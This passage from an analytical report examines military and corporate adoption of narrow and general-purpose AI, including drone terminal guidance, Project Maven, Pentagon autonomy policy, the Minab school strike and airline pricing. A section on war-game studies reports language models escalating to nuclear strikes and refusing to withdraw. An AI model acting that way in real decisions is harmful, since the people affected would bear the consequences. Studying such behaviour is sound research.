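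People make the same kind of error. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos, who was leading a platoon of Army Rangers, authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. But Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude. The sky over Kuwait was the kind of setting Ramos considers easier, which suggests that traffic and poor communications can make even open sky confusing.

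### Project Maven and drone video

By 2017 American drones were recording much more video than analysts could watch. In April that year Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven, a team that would apply machine learning to the problem. Its first task was less urgent than missile defence: to help analyse video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against Islamic State.

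The team had people label objects in images from real drone footage, and contractors trained neural networks to find the same kinds of object in new footage. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said in July 2017 that the military needed to detect 38 classes of object. *Defense One*, a defence news site, reported that the first training sets contained more than 150,000 images. The software reached analysts in December. It drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings while the video played, and analysts worked out what they were seeing and whether it mattered. The software's role was advisory on the three-level scale of delegation.

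Maven's accuracy also depended on its surroundings. Officials said that the first version was about 60% accurate on arrival in the field and about 80% accurate within days, after engineers had retrained it on local footage. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one American corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. The team could quickly retrain a narrow model for a new place, but someone first had to notice that it needed retraining.

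Narrow AI came first in image recognition, as it did in air defence, but this is weak evidence that armed forces prefer it. Nobody could buy a general-purpose model in 1980, and even in 2017 nobody could buy one that recognised objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, does a much wider range of headquarters work. Drones in Ukraine are a better test of what armed forces prefer, because engineers have developed most of the drones' guidance software since capable general models became available.

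### Drones that keep their target after jamming

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Most still need a radio link to a pilot, who steers by live video. Jamming can break the link, and so can a hill or the curve of the earth as the drone descends.

Terminal guidance software takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software records what the target looks like, searches for the closest match in each new video frame, and steers to keep that match in the centre of the picture. It keeps doing this if the link to the pilot fails. It can lose the target behind smoke or trees, or switch to something similar nearby, but the task doesn't require any understanding of what a tank is for or why the pilot chose this one.

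In the best-known estimate of its value, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an attacker would need fewer than one and a half drones per hit instead of nearly seven. But the starting figure is uncertain. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 20–40% succeed without the software, it multiplies hits by roughly two to four, rather than four to eight. The institute also found that most drones that struck armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. Neither estimate comes from a randomised comparison like Ant International's, and units may save guided drones for better targets or clearer weather.

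The number of guided drones is also uncertain. Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or half of one percent of its nearly two million drone purchases. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. That was a large increase, but at 200,000 drones a month the kits would last about five days. By 2026 CSIS called target recognition and navigation aids "already routine", but did not give their share of all drones.

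Guidance software hasn't yet replaced many people. A typical strike by one piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal, plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it. Russia's V2U has come closest. CSIS later says in the same analysis that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "fully autonomous" means only that the drone can pick a target without a pilot. Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured V2Us in 2025, found a small Nvidia Jetson computer inside and concluded that the drone could search for targets by itself. That gives the V2U more authority than a Ukrainian guidance kit has, but its software needs only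 a slightly wider range of abilities.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Both armies fly drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which jammers cannot block. The pilot keeps full control and the drone needs no guidance software, although the cable adds weight and can snag or break. An arms race creates demand for drones that get through, and fibre-optic cable may meet that demand as well as a better AI model does.

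### Why the onboard software is narrow

One reason is that guidance software has to respond quickly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves about 28 metres a second. If its camera takes 30 pictures a second, software that keeps up with the camera can correct the course about every metre. The fastest language model that Tan and colleagues tested on payments took 0.8 seconds to answer. In that time the drone would travel 22 metres, about three times the length of a tank's hull. Smaller models are faster, but they still have to compete with software that does only guidance.

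Drones also use narrow AI because their onboard computers have to be light, use little battery power and be cheap enough to destroy in an attack. Frontier models run in data centres, so a drone would need a dependable radio link to use one, and the onboard software exists because that link isn't dependable.

Developers use similarly specialised software to coordinate small groups of drones. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. People choose the target area and authorise the attack, and the drones' software determines when each one strikes. People therefore delegate substantial decisions to the software, but only about timing and movement. Three people could do work that would otherwise take nine.

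General-purpose models have begun to appear in roles further from direct control. In February 2026 *Wired* described a demonstration in which the American company Scout AI gave a model with more than 100 billion parameters a written order to destroy a truck. That model passed instructions to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and drones, which directed simpler software that controlled their movement. A drone found the truck and blew it up. This is the clearest evidence that general-purpose models can run on board, and it contradicts the idea that drones are too small to carry them. However, it was a company's demonstration on a military base, against a target that wasn't fighting back, and other software still did the steering.

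In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition, with prizes of up to $100 million, for software that lets a commander direct groups of drones in ordinary language. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's contribution to one entry would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. If so, a general model would translate a commander's orders for a set of narrow systems.

The American military was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The dispute arose because Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful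 use", though this doesn't show that it had a particular weapon in mind. In February and March it took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic. A supplier's refusal can therefore keep a general model out of weapons for a while, even if a government wants the freedom to use it there.

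### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "in the loop" never appeared in the policy, and the 2023 text still provides for weapons that leave the human out of the loop. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch such a weapon on.

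Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials must confirm, among other things, that:

- the weapon will break off an attack, or ask an operator, if it can't finish within the intended time and area;
- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it;
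- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Two exemptions from the directive's senior review cover much of what armed forces use today. The first is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It explicitly includes weapons that guide themselves to a selected target, so the Ukrainian guidance kits would qualify. The second is for supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or very heavy attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. A Patriot battery guarding a base from missiles is one example. The policy is most permissive when there is least time to react, as one would expect from Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument, but the exempt task is closely defined.

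Other parts of the directive also suit narrow systems. It adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which each system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. A developer could meet this requirement by restricting a general model to one job, but would give up much of the model's breadth. If a new version's algorithms differ substantially from those approved, the weapon needs another senior review. That would be awkward for a weapon built on a frontier model that its supplier replaces every few months.

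Narrow models face some of the same trouble. Wood and Hamilton (2026) note in *Winning by the Rules* that testing a retrained model can take longer than building the next version. In the earlier formula for drift, testing time adds to *L*, the delay before an updated system is ready. If an enemy changes its camouflage every 30 days, three days of retraining followed by a month of testing would leave the weapon permanently out of date. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies to review systems during development, which could shorten the delay without dropping the tests.

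The directive may soon change. Its update was due in early September, but Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September. The presidential memorandum that ordered the update also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) worries that shorter testing would lead to friendly fire, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, is less concerned and told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. The Patriot shootings lend some support to Gallego's worry, since a system that had been in service for years still failed in unfamiliar conditions.

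In June a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make the existing reviews compulsory. It would also require a way for operators to take manual control, records of how each system selected its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon had proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would do the testing.

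The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Under a memo dated 30 November 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), a new command is to begin operating by October 2027 and build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. If each drone has to be cheap enough to lose, its onboard computer will probably stay small, and a larger general model is more likely to run at the headquarters that sends out the drones.

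## Military intelligence, planning and staff work

Most people in a military headquarters read, write and plan. They summarise intelligence, compare ways of carrying out an operation, draft orders and fill in forms, and they usually have between a few minutes and several months to do it. The material arrives as text, maps and pictures in many formats, and hardly any of it is labelled with the right answer. These conditions favour general-purpose AI, and the American military uses it most for staff work.

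### GenAI.mil

At the start of 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the US Department of Defense were using generative AI, according to James Mazol, its deputy undersecretary for research and engineering. Mazol says the department then relied on "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). On 9 December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a secure platform that at first offered only a government version of Google's Gemini. Staff saw a pop-up on their screens that read "I want YOU to use AI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August 2026.

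On 22 September, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. Within two days, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two figures can't both be current counts of people, because a service can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol's was probably out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same total on 2 July. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted more people after that. The weekly figure might also count something other than individuals, such as accounts.

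Reports of daily use are even less consistent. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described all 1.5 million as daily users, three times Mazol's later estimate of near-daily use. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gave the same number that month simply as workers who used the platform, which is more plausible. More than half of the workforce has therefore tried GenAI.mil and, if Mazol's estimate is right, about one person in six uses it routinely.

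Most of the tasks are ordinary office work. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information, and a person familiar with its use at OpenAI described document-heavy tasks in human resources, logistics and contracting. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) also lists travel forms, policy and planning. Some uses have higher stakes. Congress relies on the department's reports to oversee it, so an error in an AI-written report could mislead Congress.

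Officials disagree about how useful GenAI.mil is. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Orders like this increase the number of users whether or not the tool helps. Another official used a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude at home to finish work in 20 minutes that would take four hours on government systems. That official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to other software, work inside an email inbox or let users build agents.

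The complaint about agents seems to conflict with another senior official's statement earlier in the year that staff had already created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. The two officials may mean different things by "agent". A saved set of instructions for answering one kind of question is much easier to provide than a system that can open files and send messages by itself. If most of the 100,000 are the simpler kind, the count is weak evidence of how much authority the department has given to AI.

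General-purpose AI came first in much of this work because few offices had a narrow system for drafting letters or comparing contracts. Rivalry doesn't seem necessary to explain this, since companies without military adversaries buy the same assistants for the same paperwork, although a defence official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed" to stay ahead of its adversaries. Some of the work, such as filling in a travel form, is also low-stakes, and a person still signs the form.

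### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System brings general-purpose AI much closer to combat. The software company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven's image recognition. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it as one map-based program that replaces eight or nine separate ones. In 2024, Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, including drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals.

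| Step | What does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find objects in video and satellite images | Narrow image-recognition models | Analysts confirm or reject the labels |
| Show detections, radar, signals and friendly forces on one map | Conventional data software | Users choose what to look at |
| Search reports, look for patterns and answer questions | A general-purpose language model | Users judge the answers |
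| Propose and rank targets | Stored target lists, with suggestions from the software | Officers decide what to nominate |
| Match a target with an aircraft or missile | An algorithm that compares time, distance, fuel and munitions | An officer picks an option |
| Order the strike | The same program passes on the order | An officer authorises it or refers it upwards |

Narrow AI came first by about seven years. Image recognition reached analysts in 2017, while Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The recognisers stayed in use, and a language model let people question their results in ordinary English, for example by asking which missile batteries had moved since Tuesday. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and suggest what an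 enemy intends.

Palantir's software uses the language model in tools that analyse uploaded documents, provide assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and let staff build functions without writing code. Sharing intelligence with allies is slow and bureaucratic work, and the software also includes a library of the rules for it. All of these are at the advisory level of delegation.

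Reports disagree about the language model's role in choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scans and summarises documents. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

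Some of the conflict may be about words. Suppose an officer asks for every radar station within range, ranked by importance, and the model retrieves them from a database that analysts compiled years ago. The model hasn't discovered any target, but it has influenced which ones the officer sees first. Drexler's point about strategic advice, that a leader can keep the choice while software draws up the options, also applies here. Its weakness is that the way the software selects and ranks the options can influence the choice.

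The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The department has raised the limit on its contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards 2026), named after the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among the system's new uses. The system began with drone video and is now general in the sense that one program serves many tasks, although many of its parts are still specialised.

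### Speed in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With the help of Maven, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven.

An earlier exercise shows the labour saving more clearly. In 2023 and 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Exercises are easier than wars, but the saving would be large even if the hundredfold difference were greatly exaggerated.

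It is harder to say how much of this comes from general-purpose AI. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day* relays an account from Manson's book in which officials credit image recognition with raising the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and language models with raising it to 5,000. The war's strike figures don't confirm the second increase. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is an average of 342 a day, and Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The figure of 5,000 is better understood as the number of targets a headquarters could process in a day than as the number it attacked. The supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets may have limited the number of attacks.

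Albergotti's sources say that American analysts had compiled lists of fixed targets in Iran over decades. AI therefore did not have to find all of the first 1,000 targets during those 24 hours. Maven could help officers choose targets from these lists and assign weapons to them.

The military also seems to have adopted AI because people could not work fast enough, as Sotala and Yampolskiy would expect. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. But the general didn't say what kind of AI it was, and passing information about a known threat to the right aircraft doesn't obviously require a general-purpose model.

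O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Central Command had mostly exhausted its target list by July, but Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had confused more strikes with victory. If he is right, AI removed a shortage of staff time, but people still had to make the harder strategic judgement.

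### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts differ, and Iran has said 168 children died. The building had once been part of a military base.

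Within two weeks, a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Early reports blamed people more than AI. Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures, as well as public information about the school. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation cited by The Decoder, one analyst did notice the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

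Later reports gave Maven a larger role. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite the headline, the review reportedly cited old intelligence and cuts to the staff who assess civilian harm, as well as reliance on Maven. In October, sources told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven had included it among the sites it recommended attacking. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, adds that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site.

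Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, September, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Neither statement rules out an indirect role, because software can work as designed and still pass on a false record, and a company whose model runs on a classified network may not see how officers use it.

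The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor wrote. Several facts therefore remain unestablished:

- whether Claude processed any information about the school;
- whether Maven recommended the site because of fresh analysis or only because it was in the database;
- whether officers carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence, known as target vetting;
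- who approved the strike, and how long that person looked at the evidence.

The early and late accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left a false entry in the database, and Maven could then have displayed it to an officer who trusted the screen. On this reading, old data, disconnected systems and weak checking would explain the failure without any error by the language model. Similarly, in the Patriot shootings of 2003, a stored description didn't fit local conditions and the crew had learned to trust the machine.

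A general-purpose model might have prevented the strike if someone had asked it to check addresses against public records. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, and a language model can check thousands of addresses much faster than analysts can. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request, and so don't get, features that would prevent such harm. He thinks checking the results of past strikes matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

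### How carefully people check

American officials and Palantir say that a person makes every decision to strike. This is a safeguard only if that person has enough time and information to disagree. If 20 people, the number in the Airborne Corps exercise, had worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would have received less than half an hour of one person's attention. The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran isn't public, and they had examined many of the targets beforehand, so the actual time per target could be much higher or lower.

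The evidence from Israel's war in Gaza is more detailed, though disputed. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It scored each person using surveillance data, such as contacts and changes of address. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, even though a check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

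If the officers' account is accurate, people nominally approved each target, but a machine did most of the deciding. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned of this with the medical system APACHE. Lavender, like APACHE, was narrow because it scored people for one purpose. Israel turned to language models later. In March 2025, *+972* and the *Guardian* reported that its signals intelligence unit was building one, trained on intercepted Arabic conversations, to answer questions about the people under surveillance. As in Maven, narrow AI proposed targets before general-purpose AI helped staff search the intelligence.

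Experiments suggest that training can reduce over-reliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public and were not making decisions in a war, but the result is a reason for caution about giving a targeting system to 50,000 new users in nine months.

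### Replacing Anthropic's models

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's Claude as the language model in Maven during a war, a rare test of how easily an army can switch from one general-purpose model to another. It had to do so because Anthropic insisted on keeping contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought its models too unreliable. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to forbid lawful military uses of software the government has bought. It designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their military products, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

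On 10 September, about six months after the designation, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models. He said that Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago". Claude was still running in Maven in early April, according to Pigman, so that move probably finished between then and July. Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* that by June the administration had told a federal court that it had used Elon Musk's AI in strikes on Iran, but this doesn't show that Grok had already replaced Claude in Maven.

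Replacing one general-purpose model with another in a few months is quick for military software. The models all accept instructions in ordinary language and can read the same reports, so a new one doesn't need thousands of labelled examples before it can start. Project Maven's first image recogniser did need them, and took about eight months to reach analysts. But a replacement for that recogniser could reuse the labelled images, so those eight months can't be fairly compared with the time taken to swap general-purpose models.

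The change also took effort. In remarks that CSIS quotes, Michael said the department had depended on a single supplier and could not easily switch on other models. He said this was because classified systems are heavily protected, so connecting a model to them takes a lot of work. A new narrow system would face the same obstacle.

It is also unclear how well the replacements perform. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He is a party to the dispute, and newer models from any company would probably beat an older one. A fair test would give both models the same reports and count the errors in their answers, but counting errors is difficult for the reasons Relins and Birks gave about summaries. By contrast, the department could measure the share of tanks that a new image recogniser misses.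 General-purpose models may be easier to replace partly because buyers can't measure any loss in performance as precisely.

A supplier's refusal can disrupt narrow AI as well. Google built image recognition for Project Maven until 2018, when more than 3,000 employees protested and the company declined to renew its contract. Several companies now sell general-purpose models that can do roughly the same work, which weakens any one supplier's power to impose conditions. Michael wants the department to keep several models available, partly because the leading model changes so often.

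The courts have not settled the dispute. In late August a federal district judge in California ruled that the designation and the actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". But the department had also designated the company under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear that case. In September Michael said that the appeals court had not suspended the second designation and that he expected a ruling within a month or two.

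### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel et al., 2024) tested how language models behave when they make strategic decisions themselves. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that included negotiating, trading, building up forces, attacking and using nuclear weapons. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training that commercial assistants usually receive.

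That study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz et al., 2024) addressed this by comparing 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed broadly but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its choices. A planner who used such a model to predict a particular enemy commander's actions could be badly misled.

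More capable models haven't removed the concern about escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the next move, and chose a public signal and an action that could differ from it. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated much more when it faced a deadline.

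The effect of deadlines matters for early adoption because Payne's games combine rivalry, time pressure and enormous stakes, the three conditions under which Sotala and Yampolskiy expected people to hand decisions to AI. If models become more aggressive in those conditions, people would face the most pressure to delegate when it is most dangerous to do so.

These results are less informative about current military use. The models were playing a game and might have used nuclear weapons just to win it, as many human players of board games do. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and more capable models were available by late 2026. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. In Maven, the model searches documents and suggests courses of action to officers, who can ignore its suggestions. An experiment closer to that work would give half of a group of officers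 advice from a model, some of it bad, and compare their plans with those of the other half, who would get no advice from the model.

### Smaller models and scarce computing

The Pentagon moved from small in-house models to frontier models in about a year, and some of its leaders now want to partly reverse that change. In September, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said it "scares" him that AI is going into everything, because there isn't enough computing capacity. He wants models that are "fit for purpose", with the right size and scope for each task. His office has not publicly lowered its ambitions, and in November, according to Newsroom America, it became the Super Intelligence Office.

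If 500,000 regular users each made 20 short requests a day, the daily cost at list prices would be about $60,000 on Gemini 4 Neon and $7,000 on the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The Pentagon can easily afford either, but it struggles to find enough secure computers because, as Mazol explained, it can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The department is asking Congress to fund government-owned data centres through a programme called AI Arsenal, and it also wants portable computing equipment for troops in the field.

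A "military" model can be large and much like the civilian version. The announced features of ChatGPT Mil mostly concern where data goes and what kinds of file users can work with. Other developers have retrained much smaller models on military material. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes how the American company EdgeRunner AI trained a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. On the company's tests of combat, medical, cyber and general military knowledge, the retrained model matched or beat GPT-5 in most settings, and it can run on a computer with no network connection.

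The company that trained the model wrote the tests too, and GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model. Answering questions about military knowledge is also easier than planning an operation with incomplete information. But a unit that has lost communications can't use a frontier model in a distant data centre, so a somewhat worse model on a laptop may still be the better choice.

Chinese researchers have taken a similar route. In November 2024 Reuters reported that a team including members of the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, to answer military questions. They called it ChatBIT and trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. This is evidence of interest but not of adoption, because the researchers didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

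These smaller models are still general-purpose by Wang and colleagues' test. The shortage of computing power therefore favours smaller general-purpose models for most staff work, and narrow models only where the task is as well defined as finding a vehicle in a photograph.

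## Corporate management

An airline sets thousands of fares a day, a supermarket reorders the same goods every night, and a delivery firm plans its routes every morning. Each of these decisions resembles many earlier ones, and the company soon learns how it turned out. But a decision to buy a rival or appoint a finance director has few close precedents and may take years to judge. Sotala and Yampolskiy treated corporate management as one domain, but companies were using narrow software to make many of the repeated decisions decades before they began using general-purpose AI to help with the rare ones.

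### How an airline decides which fares to sell

An airline that sells every seat cheaply months ahead has none left for business travellers who book late and pay more. If it holds back too many seats, it flies with some of them empty. In 1972 Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published a rule for balancing these risks, and later pricing software built on it.

Suppose a discount ticket costs $150 and a full-fare ticket costs $500. Let *x* be the number of seats left and *D* the number of full-fare passengers still to come. Selling one more discount ticket costs the airline a full fare only if *D* is at least *x*, so the airline should keep selling discount tickets as long as

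150 ≥ 500 × P(*D* ≥ *x*).

The airline should stop selling discount tickets when the chance of filling all the remaining seats at full fare rises above 30%. If past flights suggest that about 40 full-fare passengers will come, with a standard deviation of 10, it should stop when about 45 seats are left. On a plane with 180 seats, it would sell up to 135 discount tickets. The software updates its forecast as bookings arrive and opens or closes the discount fare accordingly.

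Airlines have plentiful but imperfect data. Once an airline stops selling a cheap fare, it cannot see how many more people would have bought it, so it has to estimate some of the demand it turned away. Similarly, a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

*Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) estimates that yield management was worth $1.4 billion to the airline over three years. Staff concentrated on unusual flights and left the ordinary ones to the software. Donald Burr, who ran the low-cost airline People Express, blamed its failure partly on American's ability to match People Express fares on seats that would otherwise have flown empty. As the arms-race argument predicts, competition pushed companies to delegate decisions, but they delegated them to narrow software rather than general-purpose AI.

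Shift-scheduling software works similarly. It forecasts how many customers will arrive each hour, calculates how many staff are needed, and searches for the cheapest rota that meets contract terms, skill requirements and legal rest periods. The early systems mostly used statistics and optimisation, and many people wouldn't call them AI.

Pricing may now be following the same path as fraud detection. In July 2025, Delta Air Lines said software from Fetcherr was helping set about 3% of its domestic fares, and that it aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year. Fetcherr calls its technology a "large market model". If the name is accurate, the technology is closer to a payment foundation model than to a chatbot.

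### Acquisitions, strategy and senior appointments

A company that makes two acquisitions a year and needs five years to judge each one will have only ten results after a decade. A narrow model can't learn much from ten cases. Pooling acquisitions from many companies would give it thousands, but they would differ in industry, price and purpose, and nobody would know how the rejected deals would have turned out.

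Hiring shows that more data doesn't always solve the problem. Amazon used ten years of job applications to train a system that rated candidates. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned the system after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The records showed whom Amazon had preferred in the past, not who would have done the job best. Records of past chief executive appointments have the same limitation, and there are far fewer of them.

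These conditions support the idea that general-purpose AI came before narrow AI in rare decisions because nobody could train a narrow system for them. The timing supports it too. For half a century companies had only narrow tools, and they automated fares, stock and routes but left strategy to people. Lack of time therefore does not fully explain the shortage of narrow tools for strategy.

Some areas are exceptions because they have enough similar cases to train a narrow model. Venture capital firms invest in many young companies and can collect data on thousands more. Some firms built models to rank these companies years before ChatGPT. Such a model can produce a shortlist, but it can't negotiate the price or work out whether two founders will get on.

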